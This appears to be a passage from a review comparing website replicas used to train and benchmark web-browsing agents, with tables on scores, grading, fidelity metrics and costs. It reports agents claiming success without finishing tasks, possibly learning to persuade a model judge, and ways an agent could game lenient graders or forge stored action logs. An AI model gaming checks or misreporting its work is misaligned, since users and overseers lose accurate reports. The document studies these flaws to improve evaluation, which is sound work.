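| Agent | Live sites | Extended replicas | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fara1.5-4B | 80.8% | 68.0% | −12.8 |
| MolmoWeb-8B | 78.2% | 46.8% | −31.4 |
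| MolmoWeb-4B | 75.2% | 42.6% | −32.6 |
| OpenWebRL-4B | 74.1% | 47.1% | −27.0 |
| Fara-7B | 73.5% | 40.4% | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking (general-purpose) | 61.3% | 53.7% | −7.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking (general-purpose) | 52.6% | 49.6% | −3.0 |

The ranking of the five specialised web agents also changed. OpenWebRL-4B was fourth on the live sites but second on the replicas, where it led MolmoWeb-8B by only two tasks.

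Zhang and colleagues blame the lenient grading used on the live sites. After examining the agents' runs, they concluded that the usual live judge looks only at the final screenshot and tends to trust what the agent claims. It therefore misses three kinds of failure. Some agents answered from a search snippet or from memory without opening the page that held the evidence. Others searched for a keyword but never set the filters, then returned the first plausible item. Still others filled in a form and declared success without submitting it, so the cart stayed empty.

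The Microsoft verifiers check the answer, the database, the pages the agent visited and the controls it used. An agent that leaves the cart empty has failed by any standard, but one that gives the right answer from a search snippet has arguably done what the user wanted. Part of the drop therefore comes from a stricter definition of success.

The two general-purpose models lost far less than the specialised agents. OpenWebRL-4B is a version of Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking that Yang and colleagues trained for browsing. Training raised its live score by 21.5 points, but it does slightly worse than the untrained model on the extended replicas. A model judge decided which attempts earned a reward during training, so the agent may have learned partly how to convince a judge. A less damaging explanation could be that the Microsoft team ran all the models with the same settings, which may not have matched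 those used to train the specialised agents.

The untrained 4-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 62.8% of tasks on WebHarbor's version of the 15 sites and 49.6% on Microsoft's. Both versions imitate the same websites, so the 13-point difference must come from the added content, the grading or the settings, but no one can tell from the two papers how much each contributed.

### Training on replicas compared with training on live sites

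Yang and colleagues produced OpenWebRL-4B in two steps. They first had the Qwen model imitate 412 successful runs by a larger model, then trained it by reinforcement learning on about 2,200 tasks on live websites. *WebHarbor* took the model after the first step and trained it on 2,288 tasks from 123 replicas instead. This training, which produced WebHarbor-4B, included no replicas of WebVoyager's 15 sites.

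| Test | Graded by | Before reinforcement learning | Trained on live sites | Trained on replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager (live) | Model judge | 60.2% | 74.1% | 81.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web (live) | Model judge | 47.0% | 67.0% | 70.4% |
| WebHarbor's 306 tasks | Model judge | 35.5% | 25.7% | 41.5% |
| WebHarbor's 306 tasks | Verifier | 29.1% | 19.7% | 30.0% |
| WebArena, 226 tasks | Verifier | 26.1% | 20.4% | 28.8% |
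| The same, but the agent must log in | Verifier | 21.2% | 16.8% | 26.1% |

The agent trained on replicas has the highest score in every row, including on live websites. This shows at least that practice on replicas can prepare an agent for live sites it has never seen. Its advantage over the live-trained agent is largest on tasks that involve logging in, moving between several pages or changing stored data. Live training tasks rarely include these steps.

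WebHarbor-4B's lead on the live sites is less certain than it looks because its scores leave out invalid trials, while OpenWebRL-4B's count every task. If 15 of OpenWebRL-4B's 300 trials on Online-Mind2Web had been invalid, leaving them out would raise its score from 67.0% to 70.5% and erase the difference.

The two models were trained with different step limits as well as on different websites. WebHarbor-4B could take up to 50 steps per attempt, while OpenWebRL-4B was limited to 15 at first and 30 later. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, changing only the step limits lowered the WebVoyager score by as much as 7.4 points, about the size of WebHarbor-4B's lead on that benchmark.

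The measured improvement from training on replicas also depends heavily on the grader. WebHarbor-4B gained 21.0 and 23.4 points over its starting point on the two live benchmarks, which are graded by a model judge, but between 0.9 and 4.9 points on tests graded by verifiers. The live tasks are also mostly searches for information, which may be easier to learn. But on WebHarbor's own test, grading the same attempts both ways gives a gain of 6.0 points with the judge and 0.9 points, or about three tasks, with the verifiers.

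One reason may be that the team used a GPT-4.1 judge to reward the agent during training, to match Yang and colleagues' method. Every replica had verifiers, but the team recorded their results only for monitoring. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the agent would have improved if its rewards had come from the verifiers.

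## WebAnything: reconstruction from observed behaviour, and a comparison of three systems

WebAnything builds a replica from a record of how a live site responds to clicks, typing and other actions. The user supplies a web address and any authorisation the site requires, and AI agents do the rest. Xie and colleagues, who work at two universities and the company Shanghai Qiji Zhifeng, tested their replicas against those built by WebHarbor and VeriEnv.

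### Three kinds of evidence from the live site

A single coding agent explores the live site in a browser and writes the replica. It collects three kinds of evidence:

- **Page structure:** the elements on each page, with their styles, sizes and positions, and a screenshot.
- **Resources:** the fonts, images and other media that the page loads.
- **Behaviour:** what the page showed before an action, the action itself, and what the page showed afterwards.

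Each record of behaviour is a triple (*o*, *a*, *o′*) of an observation, an action and the next observation. Unlike a screenshot, it shows one effect of the site's transition rule. VeriEnv's coding agent had to guess whether an apartment site sorts buildings by their lowest or highest rent, but WebAnything's agent can click "Price: low to high" and see whether a building with rents from $900 to $2,000 comes above one where every flat costs $1,200.

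The agent can't store just one picture per web address, because a page can have several states at the same address. For example, clicking an account menu usually opens it without changing the address. WebAnything keeps both the closed and open versions of the page and links them through the click. The closed version shows where the button belongs, the open version shows which links the menu must contain, and the recorded click shows that the menu should open without loading a new page.

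These records still leave gaps, because the agent sees only the results of the actions it tries and never the site's database. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), from the same company as WebAnything, describes training sites built with WebAnything's method. It explains that when the builder can't access a site's data, it makes up the database tables, the starting records and the rules for updating them. Xie and colleagues also prohibit payments, posting, deletion and changes to real accounts by default. The builder must therefore mostly guess what a live shop does after a purchase, as in VeriEnv and WebHarbor.

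### Why a separate agent checks the replica

The builder tests its own replica, but if it has misread the evidence, its tests will probably contain the same mistake. It may also write correct code and fail to test part of it. Sion and April (2026) measured this second problem in *Who Verifies the Builder?*. They had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write three small web services and tests for them, then planted 46 faults in the services, one at a time, and ran the tests against each. The builder's tests caught 85.1% of the faults on average. The same model caught 95.4% when it wrote tests in a fresh context, without seeing the builder's conversation. GPT-5.5, in the same role, caught 85.1%, so using another company's model brought no benefit, though the experiment compared only one pair of models.

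WebAnything's verifier also starts in a fresh context, without the builder's history. Xie and colleagues report that both ran mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, so their training was not independent.

Before each inspection, the system freezes the replica's code until the checks are over. Otherwise the builder might move a button during a test, and nobody could tell which version had the fault. The verifier operates the frozen copy in a browser and compares the results with the evidence from the live site and with a site contract, which lists the pages, workflows and outcomes the replica must have. The verifier can't edit the code. Sion and April recommend the same separation, because a verifier that makes repairs becomes a second builder.

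When the verifier finds a mismatch and the stored evidence already shows the right behaviour, the builder repairs the code. It receives the affected page or control, the action, the expected and actual results, and the evidence for the expected one. If the stored evidence doesn't show the right behaviour, the system writes a specific question and observes that part of the live site again. In both cases, the system then freezes the new version and repeats the affected checks, along with others that might reveal whether the change broke anything else.

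For example, users of Figma, an online design tool, can attach a comment to a point on the canvas, and the comment box appears there. In WebAnything's replica, the box looked wrong and appeared in the wrong place. The recording from Figma already showed the correct box, so the builder changed the code, and the verifier confirmed the new position. If the recording had shown only the comment button, the system would have had to return to Figma and click the button to see the box.

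The evidence that repairs work is better than the evidence that new observations do. Xie and colleagues read the records individually and confirmed that 18 issues on six sites were resolved. The system observed the live site again in two cases, but the records don't establish that this answered the original questions.

### What the builder's own checks missed

Xie and colleagues examined 229 pairs of reports, each with one from the builder and one from the verifier. The builder had passed its own checks in 219 of them. The verifier passed only 56 of those and failed 139. It could not complete the comparison in the other 24 because of restrictions on the live site.

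Not all the failures reveal a fault that the builder overlooked. Xie and colleagues found concrete evidence of a defect in 39 of the 139 cases, on 22 sites. In most of those 39, the two reports may still concern different versions of the replica or different checks. The 18% share (39 of 219) is therefore not an error rate for the builder.

Both agents clearly checked the same thing on the same version in only one case. The builder reported no broken images or outside requests on 25 pages of its replica of Stashmedia, but the verifier found both on three archive pages. Such pages would look different, or fail, on a computer without an internet connection, which would undermine the purpose of a replica.

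The two reports on the site of ACCA, an accountancy body, match less closely. The builder reported that all 334 controls it tested worked. The verifier tested 336 and found that 11 did not work, because a cookie banner covered them. A test program can miss this fault if it activates links directly in the page code, but a web agent that clicks on the screen will hit the banner.

### 244 sites at a few dollars each

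The collection had 244 replicas on 9 October 2026, in 14 subject areas from shopping to healthcare. This count includes any site whose home page loads, whether or not the rest of the site works. Two home pages, for Cohere and United Airlines, were blank. Xie and colleagues examined 113 sites more closely and found no confirmed problem with the appearance of 70.

Detailed construction records exist for 85 of the sites. These records show no manual coding or repair of individual sites after the initial setup. Of the 85 builds, 59 passed, six failed, five have no report, and 15 were blocked by the live site. WebAnything therefore has the same difficulty with heavily defended sites as recording does.

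WebAnything's recorded language-model calls cost an average of $2.63 per site across 84 sites, with a median of $1.60. The verifier accounted for about 35% of the total. The dollar figures are lower bounds because they leave out the cost of running browsers and some calls to GPT-6 Astra. VeriEnv's average of $3.60 includes the cost of writing tasks, so the two averages don't show which system is cheaper. Both are far less than the cost of WebHarbor's two to six hours of human review per site.

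### How to measure whether two pages look alike

Xie and colleagues use three automatic measures of visual fidelity, each of which reaches 1 for a perfect match.

**Pixel similarity** compares the colours of two screenshots point by point. The score is 1 − MAE/255, where MAE is the average absolute difference between corresponding colour values, which run from 0 to 255. Blank space inflates this score. If a page is nine-tenths white and one-tenth black, an empty white screen scores 0.9 against it.

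**SSIM**, the structural similarity index measure, compares small windows of the two images, such as squares of 7 by 7 pixels, and averages the results. For one pair of windows, the formula is:

SSIM = [(2μ₁μ₂ + *a*)(2σ₁₂ + *b*)] / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + *a*)(σ₁² + σ₂² + *b*)]

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average brightness of the two windows, and σ₁² and σ₂² measure how much the brightness varies within each. The covariance σ₁₂ is high when light and dark areas fall in the same places in both windows. The small constants *a* and *b* prevent division by zero. SSIM is better than pixel similarity at detecting a missing border or a blurred picture, but *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) notes that it is "still not a semantic metric", so it doesn't measure whether a price is right.

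Blank areas can inflate SSIM too. *Advancing Digital Twin Generation Through a Novel Simulation Framework and Quantitative Benchmarking* (2026) compares images of three-dimensional models and gives the background no weight for this reason. Web pages often have wide empty margins, which can inflate their SSIM scores in the same way.

**Text F1** compares the words on the two pages. Precision is the share of the replica's words that also appear on the original, and recall is the share of the original's words that appear on the replica. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

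Suppose the original page reads "Free cancellation until 12 March" and the replica reads "Free cancellation until 14 March Reserve now". The words "Free", "cancellation", "until" and "March" match, so precision is 4/7, because the replica has seven words, and recall is 4/5, because the original has five. F1 is 8/12, or 0.67. Word order doesn't affect the score, and the wrong date lowers it no more than any other wrong word would, although the date matters most to someone booking a room.

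### WebAnything's replicas look more like the originals

The comparison with WebHarbor covers 14 page states on five sites: Apple, arXiv, Cambridge Dictionary, ESPN and Hugging Face. Xie and colleagues compared each replica with a saved copy of the live page. Three annotators also judged the pages side by side, without knowing which system had produced which replica, and agreed on their verdicts through discussion.

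| Measure | WebAnything | WebHarbor |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel similarity | 0.924 | 0.808 |
| SSIM | 0.790 | 0.626 |
| Text F1 | 0.854 | 0.262 |
| Pages judged closer overall (two ties) | 12 | 0 |
| Pages judged to preserve more information (three ties) | 10 | 1 |
| Pages with severe differences | 0 | 6 |

The annotators' verdicts are the most convincing of these results, because the automatic measures can be badly misleading on a single page. WebHarbor's replica returned a "page not found" error for an arXiv abstract, yet its SSIM was 0.655, higher than WebAnything's 0.631. WebHarbor's tasks may not have required that page.

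The saved copies of the Apple and ESPN sites did not display properly. Without those two sites, WebAnything's lead in SSIM shrinks from 0.164 to 0.117. For Text F1, Xie and colleagues extracted the original's words with JavaScript switched off and the replicas' words with it switched on. Modern sites use JavaScript to load much of their text, so this difference could distort the scores of both systems.

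The date of the saved copies also matters. If they were saved when WebAnything's builder visited the sites to gather its evidence, WebAnything was tested on the same pages it had copied, while WebHarbor had copied the sites on other days. ESPN's headlines change daily, so this alone could produce a large gap in Text F1. WebHarbor also deliberately changes some content to make its tasks harder.

A fidelity score describes a replica's likeness to a site on one date, and a small check against current live pages shows how quickly that likeness fades. Xie and colleagues tried to compare replicas with 12 live pages on five other sites, but restrictions or login screens blocked eight. On the two Coursera pages, the replicas from WebAnything's collection had an average SSIM of 0.474, below VeriEnv's 0.534. On a Weather.com page, they scored 0.439 against VeriEnv's 0.402. Differences between the replicas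 and the live pages include redesigns, new articles and a different city's weather.

Five sites are also a small sample. Pages from one site share a design, so the 12 wins are not independent. If the two systems were equally good, one of them would win on all five sites about 6% of the time. All 15 sites in WebHarbor's first release also appear in WebAnything's collection, so a larger comparison might be possible.

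Xie and colleagues chose the pages, built one of the two systems and ran the comparison. Hiding the systems' names reduces the risk of bias, but the three annotators are anonymous, and their joint verdicts don't show how often they disagreed at first. Independent researchers would need to repeat the comparison to rule out bias from the team's stake in the result.

### More functions worked on WebHarbor's replicas

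Xie and colleagues then switched off the internet and tested whether an agent could navigate, search, use forms and change stored data on the replicas.

| Sites | Replicas | Tests that could run | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five WebHarbor sites | WebAnything | 20 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Five WebHarbor sites | WebHarbor | 23 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Five VeriEnv sites | WebAnything's collection | 31 of 33 | 29 of 33 |
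| Five VeriEnv sites | VeriEnv | 28 of 33 | 21 of 33 |

WebHarbor passed every test that could run, so all its failures came from functions that were missing or that the testers could not reach. The same is true of 10 of WebAnything's 11 failures. The eleventh may have occurred in its Cambridge Dictionary replica, which shows no message when a user looks up a word that doesn't exist.

The difference in how the replicas were built could explain WebHarbor's lead, because its coding agents and reviewers try every task from start to finish, while WebAnything's builder copies only what it can observe. However, a difference of four tests in 30 could easily be chance. Both sets of replicas may also have changed since Xie and colleagues froze their copies, which they did before the November 2026 paper on *WebHarbor* appeared.

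Whether WebAnything or WebHarbor comes out ahead overall depends on how much appearance counts. *InterWebCoder* (2026), a paper on training models to write interactive pages, describes two benchmarks that combine appearance and function into one score. IWR-Bench gives function 70% of the weight, and Vision2Web gives each half. Applying these weights to SSIM and the share of tests passed gives opposite winners:

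| Weight on function | WebAnything | WebHarbor |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Xie and colleagues sensibly report the measures separately, since the function tests would matter most for an agent that has to place orders, while appearance would matter more for testing whether an agent reads screenshots correctly.

### The comparison with VeriEnv

WebAnything passed 29 tests and VeriEnv passed 21, but these totals are weaker evidence about the two methods than they seem. On LinkedIn, VeriEnv passed seven of nine tests and WebAnything passed six. WebAnything's lead comes from Apartments.com, Coursera, Discogs and Weather.com, where its collection passed 23 of 24 tests and VeriEnv passed 14. For those four sites, the collection includes replicas that the team had imported from existing directories, so the scores are weak evidence about WebAnything's way of building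 sites.

The tests are still informative about VeriEnv. The graduate students who reviewed its replicas for Chae and colleagues found that 90% of the functions they tried worked, while Xie and colleagues' tests gave a pass rate of 64%, though the two groups looked at different samples and tried different things. With the internet switched off, VeriEnv's page for New York weather also failed because it depended on an outside data service. A reviewer with a connection might never notice that the page was not self-contained.

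Xie and colleagues also compared replicas of four LinkedIn pages with saved copies of the real pages. WebAnything's SSIM was 0.819 and VeriEnv's was 0.764. The saved pages contained a real user's content in Chinese, whereas some of the replicas had invented English text, so the scores are weak evidence of whether the information was right.

The WebAnything replicas passed 19 of 30 tests in one comparison and 29 of 33 in the other, which shows how much the choice of sites and tests matters. VeriEnv passed 21 of 33 tests and WebHarbor passed 23 of 30, but these scores can't be used to rank the two systems because the tests were different.

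### Training on WebAnything's replicas

Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, to imitate 5,856 successful runs on their replicas. They then tested it on REAL's copies of consumer sites and on WebArena-Verified, the corrected edition of WebArena.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| REAL, 91 tasks | 24.2% | 34.1% |
| WebArena-Verified, all tasks | 16.4% | 29.7% |
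| Navigation (reaching the right page) | 22.2% | 40.7% |
| Mutation (changing stored data) | 10.5% | 42.0% |
| Retrieval (finding information) | 20.8% | 12.0% |

After training, the model completed 15 REAL tasks it had previously failed and failed six it had previously completed. If training made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time. Some of the gain may also come from familiarity with particular companies' sites. The training replicas included one of Amazon, which REAL also copies, under the name Omnizon. The team checked for overlap by comparing web addresses, but REAL's copies have their own addresses, so the check could not detect overlap of this kind.

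The quadrupled score on mutation tasks is the strongest result, because these tasks require an agent to add, edit or delete something. The fall on retrieval tasks seems partly due to the answer format. WebArena-Verified requires answers in JSON, a machine-readable text format. When Xie and colleagues ignored the format in scoring, the trained model's retrieval score rose from 12.0% to 32.3%. They did not rescore the untrained model in the same way, so it is unclear whether training made the model better or worse at finding information.

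The harness could account for some of the improvement. Xie and colleagues used the same harness, with 25 browser tools, to collect the training runs and to test the model, so training taught the model to use those tools as well as websites.

Scores on a third benchmark suggest that this matters. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 long tasks that take an agent across several live websites, such as planning a trip or comparing products. It splits each task into about six conditions that a model judge checks separately. In the original tests, the untrained Qwen3.5-9B met 42.6% of the conditions on average. In Xie and colleagues' harness, with a different judge, it met only 19.7%, even though they used just the easy tasks. Training raised that to 26.0%, still far below the original 42.6%. The number of tasks completed in full rose from two to four out of 44.

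### Which system's replicas gave the best training data

Xie and colleagues also trained three copies of the same model, each on runs from one system's replicas. They compared the copies on 189 Odysseys tasks of all difficulties.

| Source of training runs | Number of runs | Conditions met | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebAnything | 661 | 10.4% | 1 |
| WebHarbor | 617 | 6.9% | 0 |
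| VeriEnv | 663 | 6.4% | 0 |

Training on WebAnything's data gave the best result, but all three scores are low, and Xie and colleagues don't report the untrained model's score on these tasks. The training may have helped all three copies of the model or harmed them by different amounts.

The training runs also differ in their sites and tasks, as well as their replicas. The VeriEnv runs cover only five sites, while the WebHarbor runs cover 16. WebAnything's runs match WebHarbor's mix of sites and task types, but Xie and colleagues' own system generated the tasks for them. WebAnything's lead over WebHarbor could therefore come from better tasks, closer copies or chance differences between training runs. Having agents attempt the same tasks on both systems' replicas of the same sites would separate the effect of the tasks from that of the replicas.

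## Echoverse: copying how an application behaves instead of how it looks

WebAnything copies particular websites, so anyone can compare a copy with its original. Microsoft Research's Echoverse, published in July 2026, imitates types of application instead. Its ten main replicas are an email service, a calendar, team chat, a machine-learning platform, a code-hosting site, an online bank, a health billing system, a forum, a music service and a lodging marketplace. In *Echoverse*, Pandya, Gupta and colleagues describe each one as a faithful copy of how its class of application behaves.

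The distinction is less clear in practice. Microsoft's *Echoverse*, a blog post by the same team, describes each replica as a stand-in for "a widely used product", and the listings in EchoStay, the lodging marketplace, come from Airbnb.

The team chose these products because much of the work people want to hand over happens behind a login, and public benchmarks rarely cover it. The team therefore has no live test for most of what its replicas contain.

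### What makes a replica deep

Pandya and colleagues call a replica deep if it supports every workflow that its tasks need, from start to finish through the interface, and if each workflow leaves a trace in the stored data that a tester can check. A bank replica without a mortgage page can therefore be deep if no task involves a mortgage. But if a task is to book a room for three, a lodging site whose booking form can't set the number of guests is shallow, however many pages it has.

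For a replica to support a workflow, its permissions and error messages must follow the product's logic, and early choices must limit later ones. Its records must also agree across users, so that a cancelled meeting disappears from both attendees' calendars. REAL's replicas couldn't do that because they keep each user's changes in that user's browser.

Depth differs from functional fidelity because it is measured against the builders' plan rather than a live site. Suppose the plan for a lodging site lets guests cancel for free until the day they arrive. If the site applies that rule consistently, it can be deep even if no real lodging company offers such terms. Pandya and colleagues don't compare their replicas' behaviour with that of real products.

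### From written scenarios to a working application

People first write a handful of scenarios, with the tasks and features they involve. AI agents expand these into a specification, and then into claims about the site's pages, stored data and behaviour that other agents can check. One claim might be that a guest can book a flat for three people and that the booking then appears in the host's list. Coding agents write the application only after these claims are written.

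Verifier agents test each claim by operating the interface and reading the database. Other agents group failures that seem to share a cause, and a third set fixes them and undoes any repair that breaks something else. An application moves on once at least 95% of its claims pass and no remaining fault is serious enough to block its use.

The agents then write tasks about records that exist in the database. A verifier agent checks that each task is possible through the interface. It can also read the application's code, which helps it distinguish an impossible task from a hard one. Repairs continue until at least 95% of the remaining tasks pass all checks, and no repair may reduce what a task requires. The team did not use the models it later trained and tested to choose the tasks. WebHarbor's team, by contrast, selected its 306 test tasks partly by running models that it then scored on them.

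EchoStay's listings, hosts and reviews come from InsideAirbnb, a public dataset compiled from visible rental listings. The site has about 3,700 listings, compared with the 50 to 200 main items in a typical WebHarbor replica, so an agent has far more to search through. The forum has 2.55 million real comments. No such public data exists for email, banking or health records, so the team generated it. The team reports 4,100 transactions for the bank but only 1,800 rows in its database, so at least one of these counts must be wrong.

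Each trial runs on its own copy of the database, which keeps trials independent and leaves the untouched original available for grading.

### Grading by database difference

Suppose the task is to book a certain flat for three guests from 14 to 16 March and report the total price. Grading would work like this:

1. When the system writes the task, it queries the seed database for the price, which is $287.62. It also records the expected change: one new booking with the right flat, dates and number of guests.
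2. The agent works on a fresh copy of the database and reports a price of $288.
3. A program called `sqldiff` compares the copy with the original and lists the differences as database commands. Here it might list `INSERT INTO bookings VALUES(5401, 212, '2026-03-14', '2026-03-16', 1)`, where the last number is the guest count.
4. A model judge compares the reported price with $287.62 and accepts it, because pages often round prices. It then compares the listed change with the expected one and rejects it, because the booking is for one guest.
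5. The task's score is the lower of the two results, so the agent fails.

Tasks that only involve finding information need just the first comparison, and tasks that only involve changing data need just the second. An agent that claims to have made a booking but never presses the last button fails because the data hasn't changed. A booking that existed before the trial doesn't count either, because the comparison covers only changes made during the trial.

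The judge receives the task, the expected result, and either the agent's answer or the list of differences. It doesn't receive screenshots or the agent's account of what it did. Deciding whether two prices match is much easier than deciding from screenshots whether a long series of clicks succeeded, so this judge probably makes fewer mistakes than the judges on live benchmarks. Pandya and colleagues argue this on the grounds that the question is narrow, but they give no error rate.

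The judge's instructions, which they print in full, are lenient in three ways:

- Extra changes don't count against the agent. An agent that books the right flat and then a second one by mistake passes, whereas WebHarbor's verifiers would fail it.
- An answer passes if it includes the correct one among other information. An agent could exploit this by listing several prices, as it could with WebArena's inclusion match.
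- Counts may be slightly off if the values are close, so an agent that reports 49 reviews instead of 50 might pass.

### Shallow and deep training, tested on two live sites

To find out whether depth matters, the team trained two copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on applications built for the domains of two live sites, the recipe site Allrecipes and the machine-learning site Hugging Face. One copy trained on shallow applications with short, self-contained tasks, and the other on deep applications, where an early action changed what the agent could do later. The team then tested both copies, along with a base model trained only enough to operate a browser, on WebVoyager's tasks for the two live sites.

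| Live site | Base model | Shallow training | Deep training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 80.0% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| Hugging Face | 48.0% | 48.0% | 65.0% |

The samples are small, only "a few dozen tasks each". If Allrecipes had 40 tasks, the five-point drop there would be two tasks, which could easily be chance. Hugging Face had 37 tasks, so the deep model's gain there is about six tasks. If the two models were equally good, a gap that large would appear about one time in six. The agent also ran out of steps on fewer Hugging Face tasks, 9 instead of 15.

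Pandya and colleagues conclude only that training on a shallow application can be worse than no training, although elsewhere they list as a finding that it is worse. The experiment also doesn't establish what caused the difference. The shallow applications came with shorter tasks, so the model trained on deep applications may have benefited from practising longer tasks rather than from a better-built site. By the team's definition, a simple site that fully supports its short tasks isn't shallow. The two sets of training runs were similar in size but not matched.

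In a larger experiment with similar results, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared *InfiniteWeb*, their system for generating websites in bulk, with the coding agent Claude Code. They trained the same model on 600 tasks from each source and averaged three test runs. Training on InfiniteWeb's sites raised the success rate by 5.7 points on the live sites of Online-Mind2Web, 6.9 on desktop programs and 3.9 on mobile apps. Training on Claude Code's sites changed it by +0.7, +0.7 and −1.3 points. Claude Code's sites averaged 4.9 pages, compared with 12.6 for InfiniteWeb's, and had less complete logic behind them. Training on poorly built sites therefore seems to help little, but the evidence that it does harm is still weak.

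### When a failed trial is the replica's fault

The guest-count control in the first version of EchoStay didn't work properly for agents, so many bookings could never register correctly. The team's example of a shallow site has the same fault. Repairing EchoStay's control made 15 more of the affected bookings possible, raising the share that were possible from 48% to 78%.

The team found different faults elsewhere:

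- On the forum, slow pages and interface faults had blocked a set of 37 tasks. Agents solved none of them before the repairs and 36 afterwards.
- In the chat application, the verifier no longer matched the data, and only 34% of tasks could be graded. Updating it raised this to 99%.
- On the code-hosting site, the server could perform an action for which the page had no button.

Each of these faults would have looked like a weakness in the agent to anyone who saw only the scores. If a share *f* of the tasks is impossible and an agent completes a share *p* of the others, its score is (1 − *f*) × *p*. In the first EchoStay set, 52% of bookings were impossible, so an agent that completes 75% of possible bookings would score 36%. After the repair, with 22% impossible, the same agent would score about 59%. Faults also shrink the differences between agents' scores. A second agent that completes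 50% of possible bookings would score 24% before the repair, which is 12 points below the first agent instead of 25.

This makes the team's most striking result harder to interpret. A model trained on the first version of EchoStay scored 16.2%, and one trained after two rounds of repairs scored 38.5%, but Pandya and colleagues measured each score on that version's own tasks. The later model had better training material, but its test could also register more correct bookings. In the team's main results, the base model scored 20.5% on EchoStay with little or no EchoStay training. If that test used the repaired version, the 16.2% probably reflects the site's faults as much as the model's ability.

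The team could have measured how much the better training material helped by running both models on the repaired site and comparing their results. It argues, however, that the effect of the repairs can't be separated from that of the training, because a repaired site allows tasks that couldn't exist before.

The cause of a failure can be harder to identify than these examples suggest. Pandya and colleagues note that a person may set a guest count without thinking about it, while an agent leaves the default. They send each failed trial back to the verifier agents, which check whether the interface allows the task, whether the records mentioned in the task exist and whether the grading was right. In unclear cases, the team prefers to repair the site.

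That rule is sensible for training, where a broken task teaches the agent the wrong behavior. In a test, it could hide real weaknesses, because live sites have many controls that people can use but agents can't. A fairer rule for testing would be to repair a control only if people can't use it either, or if the site fails to save what the user entered.

### Progress on the replicas and on live sites

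The team also trained Qwen3.5-9B on all ten main replicas and two extra ones, using 21,009 successful runs by the larger model GPT-5.4. The trained model came within 14 points of GPT-5.4's own average on the replicas, but it improved much less on live sites:

| Test | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Echoverse, average of 14 tests | 36.5% | 67.1% |
| WebVoyager, with a service that avoids blocking | 66.5% | 71.5% |
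| WebVoyager, without it | 50.9% | 55.6% |
| Online-Mind2Web, with the service | 40.5% | 43.4% |
| Online-Mind2Web, without it | 29.5% | 37.2% |

Pandya and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to the live tasks mostly involving reading public pages, while the replicas train agents to work in accounts and change records. That is plausible, but it means the live results can't confirm most of the 30.6-point gain. Avoiding blocks raised the base model's WebVoyager score by 15.6 points, about three times as much as the training did.

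More training on the same replicas eventually stopped improving results on live sites. When the team increased the number of training runs from 6,400 to 20,000, the average score on the Echoverse replicas kept rising, but the WebVoyager score rose only from 54.8% to 55.6%, and the Online-Mind2Web score fell from 40.1% to 37.2%.

There is a little evidence that training on an unbranded replica can improve an agent's performance on a particular live site. Adding EchoForge, the code-hosting replica, to earlier training material raised the live GitHub score from 58.5% to 63.4%. Those percentages match 24 and 26 successes on 41 tasks, so the gain is only two tasks.

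The two extra replicas each focus on a type of control that agents often fail to use, date pickers in one and search filters in the other. Each presents its control in 100 or more designs rather than copying any one product. Training on just these two replicas raised success on unfamiliar date pickers from 34.0% to 57.3%, and on Online-Mind2Web from 29.5% to 34.3%. Agents may learn to use a control better from many versions of it than from one exact copy.

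### Sites generated in bulk

Other systems involve less work per site and produce more sites or tasks. They start from different kinds of description, and none needs access to a live account.

*WebArena-Infinity* (Zhou, 2026) generates sites from documents such as user manuals, which, unlike screenshots, can explain what a function does. The first release has 10 sites and 1,260 tasks. Agents score notably lower on these tasks than on hand-built benchmarks, and Zhou takes this as a sign that the tasks are suitably complex. Given EchoStay's history, another possible reason is that some of the tasks don't work.

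In *AutoWebWorld*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) write the transition rule before building the website. A language model drafts a complete list of pages, actions and effects, including conditions such as having to choose a size and colour before adding a product to the cart. A coding agent then builds pages to match. Because every rule is known, a search program can find the shortest series of actions that reaches each goal. This produced 11,663 training runs on 29 sites at $0.04 per run. The sites cost about $3.80 each, close to VeriEnv's $3.60.

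The rules still come from a model's idea of how such a site works, so they may not match any real site. The system also handles faults differently from Echoverse. It replays each series of actions on the finished pages and discards any run in which a button is missing or does nothing, but it doesn't fix the page. This keeps the training data clean, but an agent tested on the site could still run into the broken button. Even so, training on these sites raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate from 5.6% to 27.4% on nine of WebVoyager's live sites.

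InfiniteWeb starts from a short description, such as "online bookstore website", and a picture of a real page whose style it copies. It writes the tasks first, then builds the features those tasks require and repairs the code until its tests pass. Each site costs $1.93. When people checked 100 of its tasks, 95 passed. The sites have a single user, no login and no server, and they store their records in the browser, as REAL's sites do.

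InfiniteWeb's verifiers give partial credit. For subscribing to a newsletter, for example, the agent earns 0.35 for a valid attempt, 0.30 for a matching record and 0.35 for reaching the confirmation. The verifier also checks a log of the agent's actions, so Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent couldn't cheat by editing the stored records. But the site keeps that log in the same browser storage as the records, so an agent could forge it as easily as REAL's records.

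In *CUA-Gym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) built 94 web applications from online research and screenshots. A tester can load any starting state into them, so the same mail application can open with an empty inbox for one task and a large backlog for the next. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes a later model trained on applications with the same feature.

CUA-Gym also guards against bad verifiers. One agent prepares the starting state and a correct final state, and another writes the verifier without access to the first agent's scripts. The system accepts the task only if the verifier gives 0 for the starting state and 1 for the correct final state. Repeating this check whenever the data changed could have exposed the outdated verifier in Echoverse's chat application. The check can't catch every flaw. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their verifiers can't tell whether an agent edited a document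 or deleted and recreated it. Their applications also leave out login procedures, network delays and server failures.

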